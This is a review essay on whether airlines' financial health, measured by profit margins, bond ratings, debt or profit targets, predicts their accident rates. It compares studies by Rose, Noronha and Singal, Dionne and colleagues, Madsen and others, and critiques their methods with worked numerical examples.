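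Rose called her results for working capital difficult to interpret. Working capital is what a company owns that it can soon turn into cash, minus the bills it must soon pay, and Rose measured it as a share of total assets. An airline with plenty of it should find it easier to pay for repairs and training. At medium airlines, more working capital went with fewer incidents, but at small and large airlines it went with more. At small ones, a rise of one standard deviation went with about 50 percent more reported incidents, even though the estimate for operating margin hardly changed. Young airlines that had just raised money from investors may have had plenty of working capital while they were expanding too fast, but this is only a guess. Her study therefore offers good evidence about profits but much weaker evidence that a shortage of ready money harms safety.

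### Evans's larger group of airlines

William Evans, an economist at the University of Maryland, studied 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987 in *Deregulation and Airline Safety* (1989), an unpublished paper. His study covered a shorter period than Rose's but three times as many airlines. He also found that airlines with higher margins had fewer accidents. His estimates were less precise than hers and only marginally significant, but nearly identical in size.

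The agreement is encouraging but not fully independent. Many of the same accidents must appear in both studies, since Evans extended Rose's sample and their periods overlap by 17 years. Evans also used each airline's margin in the same year as its accidents, while Rose used the previous year's margin, so some of the link he found may come from accidents lowering profits.

Evans also compared airlines that entered the market after deregulation with established ones. According to Rose's recalculation of his results, the new airlines had 44 percent as many accidents per departure as established airlines in otherwise similar circumstances. The result held whether he counted only companies that had never flown before as new or also included former charter and intrastate airlines. Evans suggested that the FAA inspected newly certified airlines more closely.

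Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins found the reverse for fatal accidents. They calculated that a passenger's risk of being killed in 1979–86 was 1 in 870,000 flights on the new jet airlines and 1 in 11.8 million on the established ones. But only three of the 19 new airlines they studied had a fatal accident with passengers, and each had just one. Three crashes among airlines that carried relatively few people are weak evidence about the other 16, so new airlines as a group may not have been more dangerous.

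### Why size might matter

If the link is stronger at smaller airlines, this may be because they have more freedom to vary their safety spending. Rose suggested several reasons why the largest airlines' spending might stay steady, including larger reserves and easier borrowing, so a bad year need not force them to postpone buying a new simulator. This fits the argument that managers cut safety spending when they cannot finance it.

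Outsiders can also judge a large airline's safety more accurately than a small one's. At the 1981–86 accident rate, an airline with 500,000 departures a year would average eight or nine accidents in five years. If its true rate doubled, it would average about 17, and the chance of having that many at the old rate is less than 1%. An airline with 50,000 departures a year would average fewer than one accident in five years, or fewer than two if its rate doubled. Even at the old rate, it would have two or more about 20% of the time. Insurers and inspectors are therefore much less likely to notice that a small airline has become more dangerous, and they have less reason to pay for an investigation to find out.

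The FAA may also supervise large airlines more closely, partly because its inspectors can learn more from their records. This seems hard to reconcile with Evans's explanation for the good record of new airlines, since most new airlines were small. Both could be true if inspectors watched small airlines closely when they were new and less closely later. Neither study measured how many inspections each airline received.

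Commuter airlines provide some indirect support for the idea that smaller airlines have more freedom over safety. In the late 1970s, the FAA tightened its rules on their pilots' qualifications, crew training, maintenance and equipment. Rose reported in her 1991 review that their passenger fatality rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, mostly because fewer accidents were caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather. Some commuter airlines had evidently been operating well below the standard they could reach. Even before the rules changed, commuter airlines in the Allegheny system, which was run by a much larger jet airline, had matched the jets' safety record, while commuter airlines in general were far more dangerous.

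Nobody could test whether commuter airlines' accidents followed their profits in the same way, because reliable financial accounts for these airlines did not exist. Rose thought the arguments about small jet airlines applied even more strongly to commuter airlines, but she had only anecdotes as evidence.

Rose thought the pattern could help the FAA decide where to send additional inspectors, and that smaller airlines in poor financial condition deserved more of their time. She drew no conclusion about deregulation. To do so, she would have needed to know how much it had changed airlines' profits, and whether airlines had been spending too much or too little on safety before it.

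## Bond ratings as the measure of financial health

Rose measured an airline's financial health by its operating margin in the previous year. Noronha and Singal (2004), in *Financial health and airline safety*, used its bond rating. Because a rating reflects a company's debt, cash and prospects as well as its past profits, they expected ratings to predict bankruptcy better than profits do.

An airline can also raise its margin by spending less on safety, so a researcher using margins may classify it as financially healthier just as it becomes more dangerous. Noronha and Singal suggested that this may be one reason the earlier studies disagreed.

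### A gamble with the creditors' money

*Financial health and airline safety* tests an argument about agency costs, the losses that arise when one group makes decisions that put another group's money at risk. It cites the classic account of these costs, Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). An airline's managers act for the shareholders, but much of the money comes from lenders. If the airline does well, the lenders get back only what they are owed and the shareholders keep the rest. If it fails, limited liability leaves the lenders with most of the loss.

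Suppose the example airline must repay its $400 million debt in a year. If it keeps up its spending on safety, the whole company will then be worth $430 million, leaving shareholders $30 million. If it cuts $20 million from maintenance and training and nothing goes wrong, it will be worth $450 million. But the cuts bring a 10 percent chance, again far higher than is realistic, of a crash that leaves it worth only $150 million.

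On average, the cuts reduce the company's value by $10 million, from $430 million to $420 million. The shareholders still gain, because they have a 90 percent chance of $50 million and a 10 percent chance of nothing, which is worth $45 million on average, compared with $30 million without the cuts. The lenders expect to get back $375 million instead of $400 million. If an aircraft crashes, its passengers lose far more than the lenders, and they had no say in the cuts.

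An airline that owed only $100 million would have no reason to make these cuts. Its shares would be worth $330 million without them and $320 million on average with them, so its shareholders would bear the whole loss. With these figures, shareholders gain from the gamble only when the debt exceeds $250 million. The two airlines could fly identical routes with identical aircraft and report the same 5 percent operating margin, but their bond ratings would differ. Bond ratings are therefore a better test of this argument than operating margins.

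The gamble also depends on passengers not noticing the cuts. If they noticed and the airline lost 4 percent of its revenue as a result, the $20 million saving would disappear. The shareholders would then have a 90 percent chance of $30 million, which is worse than keeping the airline safe. Noronha and Singal therefore limited the argument to industries where customers cannot judge quality before they buy.

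Lenders know about this temptation and can charge a weak airline more interest or make it promise to keep a certain amount of cash, but they cannot easily check how well it trains its pilots. Rose's reasons for owners to avoid these gambles, including the cost of bankruptcy, still apply.

### What one letter grade is worth

Noronha and Singal studied large scheduled US airlines from 1983 to 1998. They used Poisson regression to relate each airline's number of mishaps to its bond rating, controlling for departures, international revenues and the passage of time. They found that, on average, a rating one whole letter grade better was associated with a 10 percent lower probability of a mishap, and the relationship was statistically significant.

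A whole letter grade is the step from BB to BBB, for example, which takes an airline from speculative to investment grade. If mishaps were as common as they were at Rose's airlines in the early 1980s, an airline with 200,000 departures a year would have about 18 mishaps a year with a BB rating and about 16 with a BBB rating. If each step made the same difference, an airline rated A would have 27 percent fewer mishaps than one rated B, three grades lower.

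Most of those mishaps are incidents. If the 10 percent applied equally to accidents, the airline with the better rating would have one fewer accident in about 17 years. By Rose's estimate for all her airlines together, the operating margin would have to rise by about 11 percentage points to reduce accidents by as much.

Counting incidents makes a difference of this size much easier to detect. A study would need about 1,500 events in the poorer group. At 18 mishaps a year, that would take about 83 airline-years, compared with about 2,500 if it counted only accidents. However, the result would depend on how airlines and the FAA record incidents, which was also the weakest part of Rose's data.

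The average also hides whether the difference in mishap rates varies by grade, as the agency argument predicts. In the example, shareholders have no reason to gamble until debt exceeds half the company's value. If airlines behave this way, mishap rates should be nearly the same at AA and A but very different at B and CCC. A steady 10 percent difference between grades would fit a simpler explanation at least as well, such as that better-run airlines have both better credit and fewer mishaps.

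### What a rating leaves out and what it lets in

Most airlines have no bond rating, because usually only large companies sell bonds to the public. *Prolonged Credit Turbulence for Global Airlines* (Credit Benchmark, 2021) reported that the traditional agencies did not rate most of the airlines in its worldwide data. Noronha and Singal's sample therefore leaves out most of the small carriers for which Rose found the strongest link between financial health and accidents. If Noronha and Singal's result is right, the link is not confined to small airlines.

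Bond ratings can follow financial trouble, not just predict it. AviaExchange's *CDB Aviation Returns To Bond Market With $700M Offering* reported that S&P cut Spirit Airlines from CCC to D after the airline filed for Chapter 11. The CCC rating was a warning, but the D only reflected what had already happened. A crash can also lead to a downgrade, so ratings, like profits, can be a result of accidents as well as a predictor of them. Using an earlier year's rating only partly solves this problem.

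A falling rating may be partly a cause of an airline's financial distress. According to *Credit ratings improve but are still below 2019 levels*, a report by the airlines' trade association, IATA, airlines took on more debt during the pandemic, the agencies downgraded them, and the downgrades raised their borrowing costs. A downgrade, even a mistaken one, could therefore affect what an airline can afford to spend on maintenance.

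A more serious problem is that rating agencies may react to the same facts that safety inspectors see. A large FAA fine or a long dispute with mechanics might lead a credit analyst to lower an airline's rating. It might also lead the FAA to send more inspectors, who then record more incidents. Airlines with poor ratings would then have more recorded mishaps, although neither the rating nor a lack of money caused any of them.

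Carrier fixed effects would remove the part of this problem that comes from permanent differences between companies. Noronha and Singal did not use them because their airlines' ratings changed too little. Pérez-Granja and colleagues also note that ratings tend to stay the same when a company's circumstances change. The 10 percent figure therefore comes largely from comparing different airlines. Rose's estimate for margins grew when she compared each airline with itself over time, but there is no equivalent check for ratings.

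How much it matters that a bond rating also reflects the quality of an airline's management depends on how the result is used. Someone who wants to know whether lending an airline money would make it safer needs to know whether financial distress itself causes accidents. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors needs only a reliable warning, and the FAA has used credit scores in roughly this way. For that purpose, the rating's link to management quality may even be an advantage.

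Researchers can test whether the result depends on the agencies' judgement by calculating a measure of financial health themselves. The best known is the Altman Z score, a formula for predicting bankruptcy that combines working capital, accumulated past profits, operating profit and the ratio of the owners' stake to the company's debts. It reflects much of what a rating does and can be calculated for unrated airlines. According to Pérez-Granja and colleagues, Wang, Hofer and Dresner used it in 2013 to study US airlines from 1991 to 2008 and found no direct link with accidents, although they modelled an indirect one through spending on safety. This is some reason to doubt that ratings reflect only a shortage of money.

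### Airlines in 70 countries

Looking beyond the United States, Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues (2020), in *Financial performance and safety in the aviation industry*, studied 110 airlines in 26 countries from 1990 to 2009 and found that more profitable airlines had fewer accidents. Debt and ready cash also appeared to be linked to accidents, but those results were not significant in every version of the analysis.

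Khadivar, Murphy and Walker (2024), in *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, extended this to 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016. They reported that financially healthier airlines had significantly fewer accidents, as did those with better-qualified directors and stable leadership. They recommended that regulators supervise financially weak airlines more closely and that governments consider tax relief for safety spending.

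Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker's *Flying safe* (2025), a longer article on corporate governance, uses the same sample, so the two do not independently confirm each other. It measures finances mainly by net profit margin (profit after interest and tax as a share of revenue) and the Z score. The table gives its estimates for net profit margin. The figure in brackets is the probability that chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero.

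| | Finances only | Finances, directors and chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Airline-years | 2,350 | 489 |
| Main method (fixed effects) | −1.41 (0.03) | −0.14 (0.34) |
| Random effects | −1.37 (0.19) | −0.16 (0.65) |

In the main method, a net margin 10 percentage points higher is associated with about 13 percent fewer accidents the next year, close to Rose's result. The random-effects estimate also uses differences between airlines, on the assumption that nothing unmeasured about an airline is related to its finances. It is almost the same size but could easily be due to chance. The Z score is not significant in any of these four regressions, but it overlaps with the profit margin, which makes the two harder to separate.

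When Khadivar and colleagues added variables for directors and the chief executive, the link between profits and safety almost vanished. This result doesn't support their conclusion that governance and finances affect safety independently. It also doesn't show that governance explains the link, because they had information on directors for only 107 airlines, which cut the sample by four-fifths. The figures also imply that the margin estimate became about four times as precise with a fifth of the data, which is hard to explain.

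### Directors and chief executives

The governance measures are based on the idea that capable, attentive directors will make managers take safety seriously whatever the airline's finances. Khadivar and colleagues measured the directors' academic and professional qualifications, the other boards they sat on, how close they were to retirement, the size of the board and the chief executive's tenure. In the main method, airlines had fewer accidents if their directors were better qualified and had fewer other commitments, and if the chief executive had served longer. Airlines with larger boards had more accidents.

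Some of these effects are implausibly large. One more qualification per director is associated with about 80 percent fewer accidents. Each additional director is associated with about 40 percent more, so adding five would raise an airline's accident rate more than fivefold. With random effects, the result for board size disappears, and those for busy directors and the chief executive's tenure are no longer significant, but the result for qualifications holds. It may well reflect something else about airlines with highly educated boards, since a director's degree is unlikely to prevent 80 percent of accidents.

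### What this can say about US airlines

The international studies suggest that the link between profits and accidents is not limited to one country or to the years just after deregulation. They include airlines under many regulators and in much worse financial shape than most large US carriers. But the sample used by Khadivar and colleagues has few accidents, even though it covers 70 countries. Only 211 of its 6,135 airline-years with profit margins included an accident, while Rose had about 980 accidents at 35 airlines.

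They also lacked each airline's number of flights, so they used its revenue instead. An airline that makes 200,000 short flights a year at $2,500 each earns the same $500 million as one that makes 10,000 long flights at $50,000 each, but it has 20 times as many take-offs and landings. Using revenue could also bias the result for profits. If an airline raises its fares, its margin and revenue both go up while its flights stay the same. The regression then predicts more accidents because of the higher revenue, and when they don't happen, the higher margin may appear to have prevented them. US researchers can avoid this because they have departure counts for every large airline.

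It is also unclear how well the method separates an airline's finances from the country it flies in. Khadivar and colleagues describe their main results as using fixed effects for each airline, which would compare each airline only with itself. But they also report an estimate for whether the country's legal system derives from English common law, which never changes for a given airline and so could not be estimated that way. Some differences between countries may therefore remain in the results.

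Even a sound worldwide average might not apply to the United States. Khadivar and colleagues found fewer accidents where the rule of law was stronger, and profits may improve safety most where the regulator enforces little. If so, the effect at US carriers would be smaller than the average. Ownership also differs. Credit Benchmark notes that governments have guaranteed some national airlines' bonds. Lenders with such a guarantee have less reason to watch the airline, and its managers may have less reason to fear bankruptcy, so a poor year's profits may mean something quite different than they would at a US airline that could enter Chapter 11.

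## Is the link confined to small airlines?

The evidence that finances don't affect accident rates at large airlines is weak. Rose found that profits and accidents were most strongly linked among 15 small airlines, but the difference between small and large airlines fell just short of statistical significance. Most subsequent studies, which cover other airlines and later years, also found that finances matter more at small airlines, though they disagree about whether a profitable small airline is safer or more dangerous.

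### Regional airlines in the United States

Rose had only eight years of data from after the 1978 Act. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005) added 16 more in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety in the US airline industry*. According to Pérez-Granja and colleagues, Raghavan and Rhoades used data from 1955 to 2002 and ran ordinary and Poisson regressions to relate accident rates to operating margins, experience, flight length and the passage of time. They found that less profitable airlines had higher accident rates, especially among the smaller regional carriers.

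This result supports Rose's but does not independently confirm it, because 30 of the 48 years it covers are also in her study. Regional airlines also differ from her small airlines. They usually fly small aircraft on short routes that feed a larger airline's hubs, and Rose excluded commuter airlines. A big regional can make several hundred thousand flights a year, which would have put it among Rose's large airlines. If finances strongly affect safety at both regional airlines and Rose's small airlines, the number of flights is probably not the reason.

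It is also unclear how firmly Raghavan and Rhoades established the difference between regional and other airlines. *Are Unprofitable Airlines More Likely to Be Unsafe?* (2023), a student project at the University of Essex that reviews this research, notes that they did not repeat Rose's equation with separate estimates for each size of airline. Studying regional airlines alone can show a link among them, but showing that the link is stronger than at other airlines requires a direct comparison.

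Raghavan and Rhoades also reported that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978, whereas Rose found that they kept falling until the mid-1980s and then levelled off. The Essex student describes Raghavan and Rhoades's result more mildly, as a long decline that slowed towards 2002. A rule change may explain part of any increase. In 1997, the FAA brought most scheduled commuter flights under Part 121, so accidents involving smaller aircraft began to count in the Part 121 totals. If those airlines also earned thinner margins, adding them could produce a link between low profits and accidents even if no airline had become less safe after a bad year.

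Regional airlines came under scrutiny again in February 2009, when a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo and killed 50 people. The trade publication AIN (2009) reported that regional airlines had been involved in five of the last six fatal accidents on Part 121 passenger flights since August 2003. But regional airlines made roughly half of all scheduled flights in those years, so if they had been as safe as other airlines, they would still have had about an 11 percent chance of being involved in at least five of the six. Even if regional airlines were more dangerous as a group, that would not show that the poorer ones were the ones that crashed.

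### Debt at Canadian airlines

*Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) is the main study outside the United States to look at airline size. It covers Canadian airlines from 1976 to 1987, before Canada fully deregulated its industry in 1988. Like Rose, the researchers used Poisson regression, and they found no grounds in their data for rejecting its assumption about how much accident counts vary. They controlled for hours flown, speed, weather, airline size and the passage of time. Including weather improved on Rose's study, which could only separate Alaskan airlines from the rest.

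Dionne and colleagues argued that more debt could make an airline either safer or more dangerous. Debt tempts owners to gamble with the lenders' money, which economists call moral hazard, but it also pays for investment, some of which makes flying safer.

Suppose an airline will be worth $450 million at the end of the year if it has no crash, but has a 10 percent chance of a crash that would leave it worth $150 million. It could remove the risk by spending $20 million on equipment and training, but it would have to borrow the money. The figures are again unrealistic and leave out interest.

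If the airline already owes $100 million, its shares are worth $320 million on average without the new loan and $330 million with it, so the owners will borrow and the airline will become both more indebted and safer. If it already owes $400 million, its shares are worth $45 million on average without the loan and only $30 million with it, because most of the benefit goes to the existing lenders. The owners will refuse the loan, and the risk will remain.

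Consistent with this reasoning, Dionne and colleagues found that the investment effect outweighed moral hazard at airlines in good financial condition, while the reverse was true at airlines in difficulty. A study that estimates one effect of debt for all airlines would mix the two groups, and the effects could partly cancel out. That may be one reason why the results for debt in Fardnia and colleagues' study of 26 countries were not significant in every version.

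The researchers measured debt relative to equity, the owners' stake in the company. An airline that owes $100 million and has $330 million in equity has a ratio of 0.3, while one that owes $400 million and has $30 million in equity has a ratio of about 13. The ratio is misleading when an airline's debts exceed the accounting value of everything it owns, because its equity is then negative. If the second airline's equity were minus $10 million, its ratio would be minus 40, and it would appear to have less debt than any healthy airline. Researchers have to treat these airlines separately, and they are important because their owners have the least to lose from a gamble.

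In this account, a large airline close to bankruptcy should be as tempted to take risks as a small one in the same condition. The link might then be stronger at small airlines mainly because more of them are in financial trouble. This fits Rose's data, in which small airlines lost money on average in the early 1980s.

### Conflicting accounts of the Canadian results on profits

The Canadian study is best known for its result on profits. Groff, writing for the NTSB, reported that Dionne and colleagues found more accidents at small carriers when profits were higher, "directly contradicting Rose's early findings". Savage's review and the Essex student describe the result the same way. But Pérez-Granja and colleagues present it as agreeing with Rose, with the link again stronger at small airlines.

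Confusing language may be partly to blame. Raghavan and Rhoades report an "inverse relationship between profitability and air carrier safety", which literally means that profitable airlines are less safe. But they measured safety by accident rates, so they meant that profitable airlines have fewer accidents. Pérez-Granja and colleagues also describe the Canadian result as an inverse relationship, which could be read either way.

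Groff's version is more likely to be right. Two other reviewers agree with him, and Pérez-Granja and colleagues are not always reliable on the direction of results. They write in one passage that Noronha and Singal found financially strong airlines more likely to have an accident, and in another they correctly report the opposite. The abstract of the Canadian paper by Dionne and colleagues does not settle the question, because it describes the effect of debt but not of profits. The reviewers all agree that the link between profits and accidents was strongest at small carriers, and disagree only about its direction.

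If small, profitable Canadian airlines did have more accidents, the cause may have been low spending on maintenance rather than the profits themselves. Dionne and colleagues found that airlines that spent more on maintenance per departure had fewer accidents. Groff agrees with this result, as do Pérez-Granja and colleagues. An airline that cut maintenance would therefore report a higher margin and also have more accidents.

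But this explanation works only if the equation that produced the result for profits left out maintenance. If the equation included both profits and maintenance, it compared airlines that spent the same on maintenance, so the extra profit must have come from somewhere else. One possible source is the type of flying. Canada has many small airlines that serve remote places, and some may charge high prices for unusually dangerous flights. Controlling for weather would account for only part of that danger.

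The Canadian maintenance result is uncertain because US studies have not found the same thing. Rose found in her 1987 paper that airlines with high maintenance spending usually had higher accident rates, and Pérez-Granja and colleagues found no significant relationship between maintenance cost per flight and accidents. The results may differ because Canadian airlines varied less in the age of their aircraft, or because the weather control removed some of the distortion. The Canadian study alone is not enough reason to treat maintenance spending as a sign of safety.

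### Evidence from recent decades

Pérez-Granja and colleagues studied quarterly data on 94 US passenger airlines from 1991 to 2018. When they used ordinary Poisson regression with fixed effects, more profitable airlines had significantly more accidents. Their estimate was +0.97 (standard error 0.32), almost the same size as Rose's main estimate of −0.97 but with the opposite sign. They measured profit as a share of costs rather than revenue, but that makes little difference at ordinary margins.

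They then estimated separately the chance that an airline will have no accidents in a quarter and the number of accidents it should otherwise expect. Profitable airlines were more likely to have none, but among the rest, higher profits went with more accidents. Pérez-Granja and colleagues point out that only 8 percent of the quarters with an accident had more than one.

This odd pair of results may reflect a difference between small and large airlines. An airline with few flights will usually have no accidents in a quarter and will hardly ever have two, so the estimates for repeated accidents probably depend mostly on large airlines. In that case, higher profits went with better safety at small airlines and worse safety at large ones. This is only a guess, because the study compared low-cost airlines with the main carriers, not small airlines with large ones. One quarter in the data also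 has a profit margin of 50, meaning revenue was 51 times costs. That is almost certainly an accounting oddity, and it could have distorted the estimates.

The Essex student compared airlines by size, using 40 US carriers from 2010 to 2019. Across all the airlines, the previous year's operating margin had no significant effect on accidents. When the three size groups were estimated separately, a margin 10 percentage points higher was associated with 13 percent fewer accidents at small airlines, 23 percent fewer at medium ones and 36 percent more at large ones. The gap between the estimates for small and large airlines is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

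The result for large airlines may still be an error. The student describes the outcome as accidents per thousand departures, but the estimates imply that small airlines had about 85 percent fewer accidents than large ones. That gap is plausible for total accidents, since small airlines fly much less, but not for a rate. The equation also doesn't control for departures, so the most profitable large airlines may have had more accidents simply because they flew more. This problem is less likely to explain the result for small airlines, because flying more would have given the profitable ones more accidents, and the student found fewer. But one airline had a margin of minus 104 percent, and a value that extreme can strongly influence estimates from a sample of 282 airline-years.

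### The studies side by side

| Study | Country and years | What "small" means | Measure of money | Measure of safety | Result for small airlines | Result for large airlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | US, 1957–86 | Under 75,000 departures a year | Operating margin | Accidents | Fewer accidents with higher margins | No significant link |
| Dionne and colleagues | Canada, 1976–87 | Smaller Canadian carriers | Operating margin, debt, working capital | Accidents | More accidents with higher profits, according to Groff; fewer, according to Pérez-Granja and colleagues | Weaker link |
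| Noronha and Singal | US, 1983–98 | No small airlines included | Bond rating | Mishaps | Not studied | Fewer mishaps with better ratings |
| Raghavan and Rhoades | US, 1955–2002 | Regional carriers | Operating margin | Accidents | Fewer accidents with higher margins | Weaker link |
| *Are Unprofitable Airlines More Likely to Be Unsafe?* | US, 2010–19 | Fewest departures a year | Operating margin | Accidents | Fewer accidents with higher margins | More accidents with higher margins |

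Every US study that includes small airlines found that they had fewer accidents when they earned more. The studies cover different decades and define small airlines differently, so this is fairly good evidence of a link at small airlines. The only exception is the Canadian result, and Canada still regulated its airlines for most of the years studied.

The claim that only small airlines show the link is hard to defend. Noronha and Singal studied airlines large enough to issue bonds and found fewer mishaps at those with better credit. This contradicts Rose less than it seems to, because an airline with 150,000 departures a year was medium-sized in her study but could easily be large enough to issue bonds. Rose also found a significant link at medium airlines when she compared each airline with itself over time. Both studies could be right if finances affect safety at all but the very largest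 airlines.

Rose's results do not rule out an effect at the very largest airlines either. For a 10-percentage-point fall in a large airline's margin, the 95 percent confidence interval from her fixed-effects estimate runs from 4 percent fewer accidents to 20 percent more. That range includes the 10 percent increase she estimated for all the airlines in her study combined.

A weak effect at a large airline could cause more accidents than a strong one at a small airline. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, an airline with 500,000 departures a year would average 1.7 accidents a year. If its margin fell by 10 percentage points and Rose's estimate of −0.69 were correct, it would average another 0.12 a year. Her estimate for small airlines is −2.78, so the same fall at one with 50,000 departures would add 0.055 a year. Large airlines' margins may seldom fall so far, but a regulator who ignored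 their finances because the percentage effect is smaller could miss much of the harm.

### Why small airlines might differ

Rose's explanations were that large airlines have more reserves and borrow more easily, and that the FAA may watch them more closely. Groff suggests that one purpose of inspection is to prevent financial trouble from affecting safety. If inspectors visit a large airline more often when it is in financial trouble, its accident rate may not rise. Researchers would then find no link at large airlines, although there might be one without those inspections.

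There is some evidence that large airlines did get closer attention. In 1998, the FAA introduced a system in which inspectors looked for the particular risks at each airline instead of completing a set number of checks. The FAA began with 10 large carriers and did not have enough inspectors to cover every Part 121 carrier until about the end of 2007. This cannot explain Rose's results, which end in 1986. But if inspection is the main explanation for the gap between small and large airlines, the gap should have been widest between 1998 and 2007 and narrower afterwards. The Essex student still found a wide gap in 2010–19, but that study has problems, so its result counts only slightly against this explanation.

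Small airlines may also fly more dangerous routes, but that alone would not produce a stronger link in Rose's equation, which measures the percentage change in the accident rate. If flying in Alaska triples an airline's accident rate in good years and bad, a bad year has the same percentage effect there as elsewhere. Danger would have to magnify the effect of cutting costs, which is plausible because an inexperienced pilot may manage on a clear day at a large airport but not in fog at a mountain airstrip. A small airline that is losing money may also accept riskier work that it would otherwise refuse, and carrier fixed effects would not remove that change.

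Separating the effect of size from the effect of routes requires enough small airlines flying ordinary mainland routes, and Rose's sample had few.

Rose's data do not fit another possible explanation, that large airlines have too few accidents to show a pattern. Large airlines fly more and so have more accidents each, and her estimates for them are more precise than those for small airlines. Having too few accidents to study is a more serious problem in recent decades, when accidents have become rarer, and it is worst for fatal accidents. Only 11 of the 94 airlines that Pérez-Granja and colleagues studied had a fatal accident in 28 years. Of the six fatal accidents that AIN counted between 2003 and early 2009, only one involved an airline that was not a regional, which is too few to test whether large airlines become more dangerous when they lose money.

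## Accident rates when profits are close to target

Most of the studies described so far test whether accidents become steadily rarer or more common as profits rise. Peter Madsen thought the relationship might change direction. In *Perils and Profits* (2013), he compared each airline's profits with an estimate of its profit target and found that accidents were more likely at airlines close to their targets than at those far below or far above them.

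The 133 airlines he studied had 915 accidents between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, these ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting an aircraft. Like Rose, he used Poisson regression. According to Pérez-Granja and colleagues, his controls included departures, flight length, debt, maintenance and whether the airline was under bankruptcy protection. He therefore compared airlines that were alike in these respects but differed in how far their profits were from the target.

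### Why managers might care about a target

The idea comes from the behavioural theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March set out in a 1963 book of that name. They thought that managers aim for a satisfactory level of profit, which they set by looking at the company's past results and at its rivals. Economists usually assume instead that managers want as much profit as possible.

Outsiders rarely know an airline's real target, so researchers estimate it. A common formula for the part based on the company's past is

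this year's target = a × last year's target + (1 − a) × last year's result

where a is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that managers adjust their expectations more slowly. For the part based on rivals, researchers usually take the average result of the other companies in the same year. BYU's description of Madsen's study mentions only the airline's recent past.

A profit target matters most when a small saving could determine whether the company reaches it. Suppose the example airline wants an operating profit of $25 million, and its managers could save $5 million by cutting pilot training. Actual profit varies around their forecast in a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 million. If they expect a profit of $22.5 million, the cut raises their chance of reaching the target from 40 to 60 percent. If they expect $45 million, it raises the chance only from 98 to 99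 percent, and if they expect a loss of $10 million, they will almost certainly miss the target either way.

Madsen told BYU that people unknowingly take risks to reach goals, and he doubted that anyone consciously decides to cut safety spending to meet a target. Khadivar and colleagues nevertheless summarize his argument as being about airlines that spend less on safety. But Madsen controlled for maintenance, so if he measured it well, the extra accidents near the target must come mostly from something else, such as less training or crews and mechanics working in a hurry.

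Cyert and March argued that managers who miss a target start looking for new ways of doing things, and many later researchers took this to mean that companies take more risks the further they fall behind. To explain Madsen's finding that accidents are fewest far below the target, we also have to assume that managers in deep trouble stop thinking about the target and start worrying about survival. March and Zur Shapira later proposed a model in which managers' attention shifts between the target and survival.

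### The shape of the curve

A simple equation with the shape Madsen describes is

expected accidents = departures × exp(y + k × |M − T| + other terms)

M is the airline's margin, T is its target, and the vertical bars give the size of the gap between them, regardless of direction. As in Rose's equation, y is the year term. A negative k means that accidents become rarer as the margin moves away from the target in either direction.

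BYU reports that an accident is 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent deviation from the target. The 10 percent most plausibly means 10 percentage points. If it meant a tenth of the target, earning 4.5 percent would cut the accident rate of an airline aiming for a 5 percent margin by 7 percent, and breaking even would halve it. With percentage points, k is ln(0.93)/0.10, or about −0.73.

Suppose the example airline's target is a margin of 5 percent and it should expect 0.60 accidents in a year when it hits the target exactly. It should expect 0.56 accidents if its margin is 10 points off target in either direction, at minus 5 or 15 percent, and 0.52 if it is 20 points off, at minus 15 or 25 percent. An airline 10 points from its target would have one fewer accident in about 24 years than it would at the target.

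Madsen called the effects he found "statistically meaningful, but still very small". In The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012), he said that someone who flew every day could expect to go about 35,000 years before dying in a crash, and that with a 7 percent higher risk it would still be more than 32,000 years.

### Could the curve explain the conflicting results?

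A straight line fitted to this tent-shaped relationship would have a slope that depends on where the airlines in the sample are relative to their profit targets. If all were below target, higher margins would go with more accidents, as Groff says they did at small Canadian carriers. If all were above, higher margins would go with fewer accidents, as Rose found. If the sample were spread evenly above and below target, the line would be flat, and a researcher might report no relationship, as Golbe did. An uneven sample would give a slope between these extremes. With one airline 10 points below target, one on target, one 10 points above and one 20 points above, the line would show about 3 percent fewer accidents for each 10 points of margin.

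One of Madsen's own findings fits this account. According to Pérez-Granja and colleagues, he found no link between accidents and profits when he used current profits without comparing them to the target.

But Madsen's tent-shaped curve is not steep enough to explain all the earlier results. A line fitted to it cannot be steeper than its sides, which have slopes of 0.73 and −0.73. Rose's main estimate of −0.97 is imprecise enough to be consistent with that limit. Her fixed-effects estimate for small airlines, −2.78, is not consistent with it, because the 95 percent confidence interval reaches only to about −0.94. Madsen's curve could have produced that result only if it was much steeper at small airlines or in earlier decades.

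Carrier fixed effects make the problem worse. Most airlines have both good and bad years, so the two sides of the tent-shaped curve should partly cancel and pull the estimate toward zero, but Rose's estimates moved further from zero. The curve could still help explain why some studies found little or no link between profits and accidents, though small samples already explain much of that. The curve is a poor explanation for the link at small airlines.

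### How strong is the evidence?

Madsen had slightly fewer accidents than Rose, and the effect he reported is small. If we split 915 accidents between airlines near their targets and an equally busy group whose true accident rate was 7 percent lower, the difference would be statistically significant only about one time in five. His regression could have a better chance of detecting the effect if many airlines were much more than 10 points from their targets. Even so, when a study has a low chance of detecting an effect, the estimates that do reach significance tend to be too large.

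Madsen repeated the analysis with 5,829 incidents from FAA records, and BYU reports that the results held up. With that many events, the same comparison would detect a 7 percent difference about four times in five. The weakness, as with Rose's incident data, is that airlines may not report every incident. If airlines in deep trouble hide more incidents, that alone could explain why their incident rate is lower than that of airlines near their profit target. Very profitable airlines have less obvious reason to hide incidents, so under-reporting probably doesn't explain their lower rate.

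The profit target is an estimate, which adds doubt, although random errors in it would probably make the peak look lower than it is. The choice of formula is a bigger risk because researchers in this field often try several values of *a* and keep the one that fits best. This makes them more likely to find a pattern and makes its statistical significance harder to judge.

New, small and charter airlines probably have more erratic profits than large established ones, so their profits would more often be far from any target based on past results. Large airlines may also have more minor accidents per departure, perhaps because they use crowded airports where ground vehicles hit aircraft more often. If so, accident rates would be higher near the target even if targets had no effect on behaviour. Comparing each airline with itself over time would remove the effect of permanent differences between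 airlines.

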